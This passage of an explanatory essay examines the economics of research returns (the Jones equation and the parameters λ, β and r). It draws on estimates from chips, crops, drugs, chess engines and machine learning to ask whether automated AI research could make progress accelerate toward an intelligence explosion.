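Steady growth makes r easy to estimate, but it makes λ and β almost impossible to estimate separately. The field with an r of 1.4 might have a λ of 1 and a β of 0.73, or a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.36, and both pairs would produce exactly the same history. With the first pair, research productivity fell entirely because the technology had advanced, while with the second, crowding caused half of the fall (in percentage terms).

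Real data have nearly the same problem. Erdil and colleagues examined US productivity and research effort from 1948 to 2014 and found a correlation of 0.974 between them. They calculated that these 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for telling λ from β. Their best estimates were 1.33 for λ and 5.42 for β, with standard errors of roughly 0.8 and 2.5. Assuming that λ is positive, they could estimate the ratio λ/β much more precisely, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06.

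Most researchers deal with this by choosing a value for λ and working out β from it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 and an economy-wide β of 2.4, while Jones's β of about 3 is based on a λ of 1. Both pairs give an r of a little over 0.3.

The choice of λ matters once effort stops growing smoothly. Suppose research effort in the field with an r of 1.4 suddenly increases tenfold, perhaps because AI systems take over the work, then keeps doubling every decade as before. (This ignores any further increase in effort caused by better technology.) With a λ of 1, progress immediately becomes ten times as fast, and a decade later the technology is about ten times better than it would otherwise have been. With a λ of 0.5, progress becomes only about three times as fast, and the technology is about four times better after a decade. In the very long run, the technology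 ends up roughly 24 times better in both cases, because r is the same. An estimate of r is therefore useful for predicting how much a burst of automated research would eventually improve the technology, but not very useful for predicting how quickly.

Erdil and colleagues also could not rule out a λ of zero in the US data, which would mean that research effort has no effect on productivity growth. Hardly anyone believes that, and poor data are a better explanation. The measure of effort came from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who divided spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This measure is a crude stand-in for all the research that makes an economy more productive. Still, the US estimates of r depend on a belief that research drives growth, which the data support only weakly.

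### Where the model is too simple

Jones's equation represents research effort as a single number, so enough weak researchers always add up to one strong one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. According to the equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli considers implausible. Counting a brilliant researcher as ten or a hundred ordinary ones only changes how many students it takes. This is a serious weakness when the equation is applied to AI, because more efficient software lets a company run more copies of a system, but a million copies may still be unable to do the part of the work that no single copy can do.

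The equation also treats the exponents as constant, but there is no strong reason to expect that in reality. A field might have a long run of easy discoveries and then hit a physical limit, or a new method might suddenly make more discoveries easy. Davidson and Houlden allow for a limit by assuming that AI software has a maximum possible efficiency. In their model, r falls by a fixed amount each time the software doubles in quality, until it reaches zero at the maximum. Cunningham and colleagues let the exponents vary freely, so a measured value describes a field only as it is now. Ord makes the more basic objection that raising A to a power is only one of many possible ways to relate past progress to future progress. He shows that some conclusions about explosive growth depend on that choice.

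Estimates of r and β also depend on how the technology is measured. Doubling the diameter of a telescope's mirror quadruples its area, so an economist who measures telescopes by area will find twice the r and half the β of one who uses diameter. Tadepalli makes the general point that the level of a technology "has no natural units". Switching from diameter to area could move telescopes from a β above 1 to one below 1, although it could not make a positive β negative. Comparing r across drugs, crops and chips is therefore risky. AI does have a sensible measure for studying self-improvement, which is how much research the software can do with a given amount of computing.

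The equation also includes no causes other than effort and past progress. If something else slows a field down while its technology advances, an economist who fits the equation to the data will attribute the slowdown to β. Tighter safety rules and competition from cheap generics would both make drug research look fished out and make the estimate of its r too low. Conversely, a study of AI that counts only researchers would attribute to their ideas progress that extra computing for experiments made possible, and its estimate of r would be too high.

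## When a feedback loop outruns falling returns

A better drug doesn't add drug researchers, but once AI systems can do all of AI research, a more efficient AI lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Adding this feedback to the Jones equation shows when it is strong enough to outweigh falling returns.

### The condition for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* represents this link by setting research effort equal to computing times efficiency:

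E = c × A

Here c is the fixed stock of computing that runs the AI researchers, and A is how much research they do with a given amount of it. Substituting c × A for E in the Jones equation gives:

growth rate of A = θ × (c × A)^λ × A^(−β) = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

When A rises by 1%, the larger workforce raises the growth rate by λ percent, and the net effect of past progress lowers it by β percent. Growth therefore speeds up if λ exceeds β, that is, if r exceeds 1. It slows down if r is below 1 and stays steady if r equals 1. Epoch AI calls the speed-up "foom" and the slowdown "fizzle", terms borrowed from the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

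Cunningham and colleagues reach the same condition by adding the strengths of two feedback loops. Past discoveries feed directly into new ones with a strength of 1 − β, and AI researchers add a second loop with a strength of λ. Progress accelerates by itself if the sum is more than 1. Farming and chipmaking have only the first loop, which is too weak on its own to cause this acceleration.

The second loop has several links whose strengths multiply, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. Most measurements of AI progress track the computing needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers depends on the computing needed to run one. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a fourfold gain in training efficiency lets a company run only two to four times as many copies. At the low end of that range, each doubling of training efficiency adds only half a doubling of researchers, and r would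 have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. But better training also produces more capable systems, and one very good researcher may be worth more than several extra copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that it is unclear how a single measure should weigh these two gains.

The derivation also assumes that the amount of computing power stays constant and that thinking is the only input to research. Growth in computing power would make acceleration easier, but the need for computing power to run experiments could make it much harder. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), if extra researchers are a poor substitute for that computing power, progress accelerates only if β is below zero.

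### Three worked cases

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β) with a feedback loop and by 2^(−β) without one, since effort then stays fixed. The table compares three invented fields, each with a λ of 0.6 and a first doubling that takes six months.

| Field | β | r | Growth rate, per doubling of A | Research productivity, per doubling of A | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
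| Loop, r above 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Up 7% | Down 46% | 3.7 years |
| Loop, r below 1 | 0.75 | 0.8 | Down 10% | Down 55% | 8.3 years |
| No loop | 0.5 | 1.2 | Down 29% | Down 29% | 37 years |

Progress accelerates by itself only if r exceeds 1 and the technology supplies its own researchers, so an r of 1.2 can mean acceleration in one field and near-stagnation in another. Computer chips have an r of about 5 on Jones's figures, but their progress never accelerated by itself because better chips did not multiply the engineers who design them. Drug approvals seem to have a β above 1, so even if drugs could do research, progress would slow unless λ was also above 1.

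Research productivity falls faster in the field that accelerates than in the one without a feedback loop. The accelerating field has twice as many researchers, so it makes 7% more progress even though each researcher contributes less.

The result changes if effort is measured in computing instead of researchers. In the accelerating field, each doubling takes 87% more researcher-years than the one before but 7% less computing, because the same chips run for less time. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a test of this second kind for recursive self-improvement, in which each system must help produce a successor that can make comparable further improvements with less work. Sunehag points out that progress can also speed up without passing this test if a society adds people and machines to a problem quickly enough, even while each improvement takes more total work.

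Chan and colleagues work through a faster case, with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, found by averaging estimates for three areas of AI research. Each doubling then raises the growth rate by 31%. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. The timing depends heavily on λ. With the same r of about 1.4 but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years.

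### Long bursts below the threshold

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) separates two effects of full automation. Progress first jumps, because a company can suddenly run far more AI researchers than it ever had human ones. After that, the feedback loop determines whether progress speeds up further or slows down.

The jump can matter a lot even if r is below 1. Suppose A doubled every six months before automation, and automation immediately makes progress five times as fast. With an r of 0.8, as in the table, each doubling then cuts the pace by about 10%. Progress slows to its old pace after about fifteen doublings, when A has risen more than 30,000-fold. Those doublings take about 3.7 years, compared with nearly eight at the old pace.

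Much of the progress comes early. The first year has seven doublings, compared with two at the old pace. With an r of 1.2 and the same initial jump, it would have sixteen. Progress would be extraordinarily fast in both cases, and a slowdown from five times the normal pace may go unnoticed for some time.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds something similar in a model that borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other. In Burtsev's model, an improvement in AI amplifies itself if the extra research it makes possible outweighs the growing difficulty of further progress. In the notation used here, his number is r multiplied by the share of AI-generated gains that survive testing, training and deployment and reach the next system. In one scenario the number stays below 1 throughout,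 yet feedback still brings artificial superintelligence forward from 96 years away to 74. Burtsev chose the inputs for illustration, so the dates mean little, but the scenario shows how feedback too weak to sustain itself can still add up over a long period.

Burtsev also shows that a group of companies can be above the threshold even when each company alone is below it. An improvement at one company helps researchers at another, whose work then benefits the first. Measuring the loop inside a single company could therefore underestimate the feedback across the industry.

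### How much progress could fit into a year

Davidson and Houlden combined an initial jump, a feedback loop and an upper limit on software in one simulation. It starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. The computing available for research stays constant from then on. They drew the inputs at random many times from these ranges:

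| Input | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Estimates by AI researchers and a simple economic model |
| r just after the speed-up | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Past software progress, with several adjustments |
| λ for AI researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Judgement |
| Possible improvement before software reaches its limit | 10^6 | 10^11 | 10^16 | Comparison with human learning, and guesses |

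The median λ is only 0.3 because they assume that research input is half labour and half computing for experiments. With an r of 1.2, each doubling of software raises the growth rate by just 3.5%, and r declines as software approaches its limit.

They put the chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and at least ten years at about 20%. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months are about 40% and 10%. A "year of progress" means what better software and more computing together have recently achieved in a year. They assume that software supplied half of that, so getting three years of progress in one year from software alone would require software to improve at six times its recent pace.

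The initial speed-up accounts for most of the one-year result. They treat each doubling between 2 and 32 as equally likely, so the chance of an initial speed-up of at least six is 60%. The chance of at least twenty, enough for ten years of progress in one, is 17%. The full simulation gives 57% and 18%, so the results would be almost the same if the pace stayed constant after the initial jump. The loop matters more for the shortest bursts. Ten years of progress in four months requires sixty times the recent pace, well above the maximum initial speed-up of 32, yet it happened in 12% of the runs.

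These probabilities are therefore no more reliable than the guess about the initial speed-up. Five AI researchers gave estimates equivalent to a tenfold speed-up of software when asked for a total, but 28-fold when asked about separate sources of speed-up. A simple economic model gave fifteenfold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of eight, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements. That adjustment is sensible, but five people's opinions are weak evidence, and nobody has observed 900 times the usual research labour working with an unchanged stock of computers.

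The limit on software is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden estimate that training the first fully automated researcher would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. They then add up ways to learn more efficiently than a brain does, such as better data and closer coordination between AI systems. For fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm, they suggest a factor of "maybe" 3 to 30, but give no argument that rules out 300 or 3,000. Even their lowest limit leaves room for a millionfold improvement, whereas the measured gain in training efficiency for GPT-2's level of performance was 700-fold over seven years. The guess about the learning algorithm hardly affects the chance of three years of progress in one year, which would fit under any limit in their range, but it matters much more for the chance of ten years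 of progress in one.

Running the simulation thousands of times cannot make these inputs more accurate, and its authors say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". They are more confident that AI progress over a full year could easily be more than three times as fast as now, and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. This conclusion also depends on the guessed ranges, but is less sensitive to their exact values. When they modelled a gradual build-up to full automation, with ranges adjusted for the earlier start, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%.

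### Acceleration without infinity

With an r of 1.2 and a λ of 0.6, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into seven and a half years, at which point A becomes infinite in the equation, which mathematicians call a singularity. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this outcome, whereas Chan and colleagues use it to mean only that years of progress happen in months or less. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, since the model would stop matching reality before then. He asks what kinds of acceleration the mathematics implies.

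Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is the exponent on A in the equation for how much A gains per year. Both versions of r equal 1 when λ equals β, but they can differ otherwise. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, Ord's r is 1.1 instead of 1.2.

If the yearly gain is proportional to a power of A, every case that keeps accelerating ends in a singularity. Ord shows that other formulas behave differently. His main example is:

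amount added to A per year = A × log A

The growth rate is then log A, which rises by a fixed amount, not a fixed percentage, each time A doubles. The hundredth doubling takes roughly a hundredth as long as the first. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... has no upper limit, so A grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at any given date. This could happen if AI researchers learned from each other, so that each one's contribution rose slightly with their total number. Ord considers this a narrow possibility, since fishing out or stepping on toes could easily prevent it.

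Ord's stronger objection to the singularity is that feedback takes time. The Jones equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems have to design, train and deploy a successor before it can contribute anything. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations can occur before any given date. Each generation adds a finite amount to A, so A stays finite however large the gains are.

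A true singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Generation times of a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit. Generation times of a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on add up to two years, so infinitely many generations could happen within that time. Adding the same amount to A in every generation would then be enough for a singularity.

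Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. The longest training runs now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. To test the effect of retraining, Davidson and Houlden assumed that developers would use some of their software gains to shorten training, halving its length each time the pace of progress doubled. This barely changed the probabilities, but their assumption sets no minimum length for a training run. Burtsev finds that the delay also limits how fast improvements can amplify themselves. If his reproduction number is 1.5, an extra improvement can grow by at most half in each development cycle, however much research the company does.

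Ord suggests that progress in an intelligence explosion might speed up while automation shortens the generation time, then settle into steady exponential growth at machine speed, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit. The steady phase could still be extremely fast. If the generation time stopped falling at one month and A doubled in each generation, A would rise about 4,000-fold a year.

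This makes it hard to tell from early data where a process is heading. Ord's example is a measure of AI that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If that pattern continued, the measure would stay finite at every date, even though the early growth looks like the start of a run to infinity. Whether a singularity occurs depends on how the loop behaves at every higher level of AI capability, so no measurement over a limited period can settle it. Ord still counts measured returns above the threshold as limited evidence for an explosion and returns below it as limited evidence against one. Speed alone is a worse guide because, as Burtsev notes, a large research budget can produce rapid progress without self-amplification, while a loop that has just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary progress for a while.

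## Returns to research measured across industries

Whether a feedback loop accelerates depends on r, which can be estimated in fields with a long record. The best-known measurements are from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* compares research effort with progress in computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the US economy as a whole. Research productivity fell in almost every case, but the figures imply values of r ranging from below 0.2 to about 5.

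### How the method works

Bloom and colleagues divide the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it. For chips, they use growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which is about 35% a year with continuous compounding. For crops, they use growth in the harvest per acre. For the whole economy, they use the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain, which economists call total factor productivity growth.

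The number of researchers is calculated by dividing R&D spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers for 35 years and makes steady progress, while their pay rises 2% a year faster than prices. Its inflation-adjusted budget doubles, so its progress per inflation-adjusted dollar halves, even though each researcher achieves as much as before. Dividing by wages removes this effect. Eroom's law adjusts spending only for inflation, so part of the decline it describes probably reflects rising pay for scientists.

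Research productivity is measured as the rate of improvement divided by research effort, so if a technology improves at a steady rate, its measured productivity must fall exactly as fast as effort rises. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al.) assumes constant 35% growth for chips and finds that effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which means productivity fell 18-fold. In the US economy, effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and productivity has fallen 41-fold, with slower growth contributing less than a factor of two. The rate of decline therefore mostly reflects how fast research effort grew. Estimating how much progress the extra research produced requires r, the returns to research.

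### From rates of decline to r

β is the rate of decline divided by the growth rate of the technology. Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1, so r is 1/β. In the table, the ranges for crops and diseases come from broader and narrower measures of research effort, and the range for companies comes from four measures of growth.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
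| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 | 0.4 for the narrow measure |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | None given | – |
| Deaths from all cancers | 1975–2006 | −0.6% to −5.7% | None given | – |
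| Deaths from breast cancer | 1975–2006 | −6.1% to −10.1% | None given | – |
| Deaths from heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7% to −7.2% | None given | – |
| US public companies | Three decades | −4.5% to −14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |

NBER's widely read summary, *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, reports that research productivity falls by 6.8% a year for chips, 4 to 6% for crops and 3.5% for drugs. The chip and drug figures match those in the paper it summarizes. The crop figure is the paper's own rounded average, and individual crops range from a 9.9% fall for corn to a 1.3% rise for cotton. The paper also gives the decline for the whole economy as both 5.1% and 5.3%, but the difference hardly affects r.

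For chips, research productivity fell 6.8% a year while transistor density grew 35% a year. This gives a β of 0.2 and an r of about 5, so each doubling of research effort produced about five doublings of density. For the economy, productivity fell about 5% a year against growth of 1.5%, which gives an r of 0.3. The rounded crop figures, with yield growth of 1.5% a year, give an r between 0.25 and 0.4. Most individual crops have a lower r because their yields grew by less than 1.5% a year in the period studied.

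Chips therefore have an r above 1 and the economy has an r below 1, although research productivity fell in both. It fell faster in chip research, even though r was about 17 times as high there. Bloom and colleagues explain that better chips were so valuable that the industry kept expanding its research, which pushed research productivity down. Thorstad uses the 18-fold fall in chip research productivity as evidence against an intelligence explosion, but chips have the highest r in the table.

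When Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with a λ of 0.75, the declines in research productivity shrank to 5.1% a year for chips, 4.1% for the economy and 2.0% for drugs. But β shrinks along with λ, so r hardly changes.

The company figures are closest to the threshold, but they are the least reliable in the table. Bloom and colleagues measured progress by growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. All of these can rise without new ideas, and fast-growing companies tend to slow as they mature anyway. The main analysis also leaves out decades in which a company shrank, which raises average growth and so probably overstates r.

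These fields are also not a random sample, because Bloom and colleagues reported only cases where they could match progress to the research behind it. Erdil and colleagues quote the Bloom team's explanation that they left out the falling price of light because they could not add up the research into generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs behind it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a set of lecture slides on the Bloom paper, Bui (2025) raises the related worry that the cases are all established technologies.

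Cancer research shows why a field's age might matter. Its productivity rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell. Each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas get easier to find before they get harder to find.

### Drugs and the choice of unit

For drugs, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by the number of approvals each year rather than by percentage improvement. Research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Approvals per unit of effort fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered, for a fivefold fall overall. The decline up to 2007 averaged about 6% a year, close to the rate in Eroom's law. The average for the whole period is lower, at 3.5%, because it includes the recovery.

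The paper gives no β for drugs because a count of approvals is not a growth rate. Suppose companies win 25 approvals every year while research effort grows 5% a year, roughly its historical rate. If each new drug makes medicine as a whole 0.1% better, medicine improves by 2.5% a year and r is 0.5. If each makes it 0.4% better, medicine improves by 10% a year and r is 2, even though approvals per researcher fall equally fast in both cases.

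β for drugs seems to be above 1 only if the level of technology is measured by the number of drugs approved so far. By that measure, every 25 additional drugs are a smaller percentage gain than the 25 before. That measure is reasonable if each drug adds a fixed amount of health, but nobody has shown that it does. The record of approvals shows that drug research became less productive, but not whether β is above or below 1.

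Counting the lives that medicine saves does not solve the problem. US life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, which is a fixed amount rather than a fixed percentage. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a unit in which exponentially growing effort eventually produces exponential progress, even if that means using the logarithm or the exponential of the original measure. For life expectancy, this would mean treating every extra year as the same percentage improvement, and r would depend on the percentage chosen.

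Transistor density is a natural unit for measuring progress in chips, but it is not the same as economic value. If a chip with twice as many transistors is twice as valuable, r is about 5 in either unit. If it is only 15% more valuable, r measured by value is about 1, and below 15% r is less than 1. In the 2020 version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues also measured progress by the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity. By that measure, research productivity fell by 3.2 to 6.1% a year, according to Bui's slides. This confirms the decline, but r is above 1 only if the industry's total factor productivity grew faster than its research effort.

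Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the paper, objects to treating exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, a chip has about 32 million times as many transistors, so it is not surprising that the next doubling takes many more people than the first. Measured by transistors added per researcher, chip research became more than 100,000 times as productive between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues accept part of this point and say that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The objection is a good reason not to say that chip ideas became 18 times harder to find, but it doesn't change r, which compares the same two growth rates however we describe them.

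A feedback loop depends on how much research a technology can do, and none of these units measures that. The table is therefore good evidence that r varies enormously between fields, but it is a poor guide to the value of r in AI.

### More products and missing inputs

Several economists have argued that the figures for the whole economy are misleading because research now covers many more products. If an economy has ten times as many researchers but also ten times as many products, each product has as many researchers as before and may improve just as fast. Aggregate research productivity would then seem to fall tenfold even though researchers were as effective as before.

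Bloom and colleagues studied single products partly to answer this objection. Research productivity also fell for transistor density and corn yields, where a growing range of products cannot be the explanation. They concede that research on existing products could be getting harder while inventing new ones stays as easy as ever, provided that the effort spent on inventing them has not grown. They consider this unlikely, since it is hard to see why a growing economy would neglect the more productive kind of research. The objection could still change the estimate of r for the economy, but not the estimates for chips and crops.

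Mismeasured effort is harder to dismiss. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow measure often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base. In an extreme example, counting only Intel, which accounted for just 0.4% of chip R&D in 1971, would make the measured fall in research productivity 347-fold instead of 18-fold. The most conservative count of the whole industry gives an eightfold fall. Even so, the corresponding values of r range from about 2.6 to 7.3, all well above 1.

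The estimate of r for cotton is much less stable. Cotton yields grew by about 1.4% a year, judging by the paper's figures. Research on cotton seeds alone grew by 5.9% a year, and dividing yield growth by research growth gives an r of about 0.24. If we also count research on pesticides and other crop protection, research effort grew by only 1.3% a year and r rises to about 1.1, which moves cotton from below the threshold to above it.

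Bui summarises two replies by Bloom and colleagues to doubts about their data. First, research effort doubles every 10 to 15 years, so productivity could have stayed constant only if the technology's true growth rate had doubled just as often, and it has not come close to doing so. Second, an unmeasured input, such as knowledge from other fields, would create a false decline in productivity only if it had grown more slowly than the measured inputs.

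These replies are convincing about the direction of research productivity but less so about r. A constant error in measured growth would change r while barely affecting the downward trend. Research effort grew by 4.3% a year, so if the US economy's total factor productivity had really grown by 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%, r would be about 0.6 instead of 0.35. For r to reach 1, productivity would have to have grown at almost three times the measured rate, and that gap seems too large to be an accounting error.

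Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, draw mainly on farming to make a different criticism. Bloom and colleagues compare each year's growth with the same year's researchers, but research adds to a stock of knowledge that pays off over many years and gradually loses its value. The delay matters little when research effort grows steadily, for the same reason that it does not distort the long-run trend in drug approvals. The loss of value is a more serious problem because some research is needed just to maintain existing gains, such as crop yields when pests adapt to a resistant crop. A growing need for such research would look like new ideas getting harder to find.

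### Faster obsolescence

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) applies a similar approach to manufacturing and concludes that ideas are not getting harder to find. It uses confidential US Census data with more than 670,000 yearly observations of factories and other establishments from 1977 to 2018. Up to 1991, a company with 1% more R&D spending had about 0.010% higher productivity the following year. From 2008 to 2018, the figure was 0.019%.

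The return on an extra dollar of accumulated R&D also rose. Assuming R&D loses 15% of its value each year, that dollar brought in about 9 cents of revenue a year in the earliest period and 24 cents in the latest. In theory, companies invest until the return on the last dollar just covers its cost, so a higher return implies that R&D became more expensive to hold. Ando and colleagues ruled out interest rates, taxes and researchers' pay, and concluded that R&D must be losing value faster as rivals replace one another's products.

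Ando and colleagues checked this by looking at how companies respond to competitors. Companies spend less on R&D when their rivals spend more, and this effect has grown. From the size of the effect, they estimate that R&D lost about 12% of its value a year in the earliest period and 32% in the latest. The increase is only about twice its standard error, so its exact size is uncertain. But at 32%, a company has to replace almost a third of its R&D stock every year to keep it from shrinking, which could explain why heavier spending has not produced faster growth.

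*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* reaches a compatible conclusion from 45 years of patenting by US firms, finding that patents per unit of R&D have increased. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as Erdil and colleagues warn, changes in patent law can raise the number of patents without any change in research.

Ando and colleagues also ask why companies have kept raising their R&D budgets if research productivity fell by 8 to 10% a year. One answer is that companies will pay more for an improvement that is worth more. Drug companies did this for decades, as their profits rose along with their costs.

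The rise in company returns does not contradict the fall that Bloom and colleagues measured. Ando and colleagues compare companies within the same industry and control for changes that affect them all in a given year. If ideas became harder to find for every company at once, this comparison would not show it. A company can also gain revenue by taking customers from a rival. If its new product is 5% better than the rival's and captures the whole market, the company gains all of the rival's sales, even though the technology has improved by only 5%.

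If Ando and colleagues are right about obsolescence, the economy's r of 0.3 partly reflects stronger competition and overstates how much harder ideas have become to find. This objection applies less to the chip estimate, because transistor density measures the best chips available and does not fall when one company's product displaces another's. Ando and colleagues also accept that narrow technical fields like this one can run out of easily found ideas.

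## Returns to research in software and AI

Software is a closer comparison for AI research than crops or transistors, and a natural measure of its efficiency is how much computing a program needs for a given task. Erdil and colleagues made the first systematic estimates of r for software, covering a chess engine and four other kinds of program.

### A chess engine

Stockfish is a free chess program with unusually good records of both effort and progress. Developers estimate how much each update adds to its Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. Doubling the computing Stockfish uses adds about 99 Elo points, so an update worth 99 points counts as a doubling of efficiency. Erdil and colleagues used this conversion to get 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the network where developers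 try out proposed changes.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. That method assumes steady growth, but efficiency jumped in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues therefore fitted the Jones equation to the whole history, allowing for sudden jumps. They found a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that r, a 23% yearly rise in testing would sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. On this reading, Stockfish improved faster than that because it started well below the level its research effort could support.

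An r of 0.83 is only slightly more than one standard error below 1, so the true value could easily be above 1. If r is 0.83 and better chess engines could do the research on chess engines, the growth rate would fall very gradually, by about 6% with each doubling of efficiency.

The chess data also support the assumption that effort matters, while the US productivity data barely support it. If testing had no effect on progress, a link this strong between the two would appear by chance only about 0.4% of the time. But developers may run more tests when they already have promising ideas, and Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for that.

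The chess estimate has the best data, which is why Epoch AI gives it more weight than the others. But the number of tests reflects computing for experiments at least as much as developers' work, so the estimate is a poor guide to what extra researchers could achieve without extra computing.

### Four fields with one data point each

The other four estimates cover computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. Computer vision programs interpret images, and reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. SAT solvers work out whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest way to supply a chain of shops. These estimates measure effort by the number of people who published papers on each subject.

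| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% range for r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four medians are above 1, but each rests on a single data point, the average rate of progress over the whole period. One number cannot determine both λ and β, so Erdil and colleagues began with a wide range of possible values and used the data point to estimate which were more likely. Before they added any data, the 90% range for r ran from 0.03 to 37. The data point narrowed it a great deal, but the results still depend on the starting assumptions, and one observation is not enough to check whether the Jones equation fits the field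 at all.

The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues derived its two-year doubling time by combining the two-year doubling in Moore's law with a statement in one paper's abstract that better algorithms had at least as much impact as better hardware.

Fast progress is poor evidence of a high r. Efficiency doubled about eight times as fast in computer vision as in linear programming, but the number of researchers also grew nearly nine times as fast. Dividing efficiency growth by researcher growth gives an r of about 1.5 in both fields.

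The computer vision estimate measures the computing needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning estimate measures how much practice a system needs. Neither measures the cost of running a system, on which the feedback loop depends.

### From training efficiency to AI labour

Forethought considered the computer vision estimate of 1.4 the most relevant, and said that unpublished work by Epoch AI suggested a value at least as high for language models. It also roughly calculated an r of 4 for algorithms in general, since the typical family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Forethought advises particular caution about this figure, and nearly half of the families had hardly improved.

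Forethought then adjusted its estimate of r upward in two ways. Developers also improve a model after its main training run, for example by giving it tools or better instructions, and find ways to make it produce words faster. These gains multiply the gains in training efficiency and could raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities could plausibly raise it by another factor of two. For instance, developers made ChatGPT by modifying an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold useful conversations. ChatGPT was far more useful than the original, but a measure of training efficiency would barely reflect the improvement. With both adjustments, Forethought's best guess for r was about 1 to 4.

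Forethought then lowered its range to about 0.5 to 2, because all the historical progress took place while computing was growing. Researchers could run more and larger experiments each year, which they could not do on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought concluded that a software intelligence explosion was "at least decently likely", though nobody could be confident either way.

In proportional terms, a range of 0.5 to 2 is centred on the threshold of 1, so the answer depends on the downward adjustment for fixed computing, which halves r. The centre would be 1.5 if fixed computing reduced r by only a quarter, and 0.5 if it reduced r by three quarters. None of the three adjustments comes from a measurement, so the estimate is a careful guess that starts from one data point about image recognition.

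### Two growth rates

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r for language models directly, by dividing growth in algorithmic efficiency by growth in research effort. They define growth in effort as the average growth of researchers and computing, weighted by how much companies spend on each. They assume that effort tripled each year, because staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year.

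When quantities multiply each year, the growth rates to compare are logarithms:

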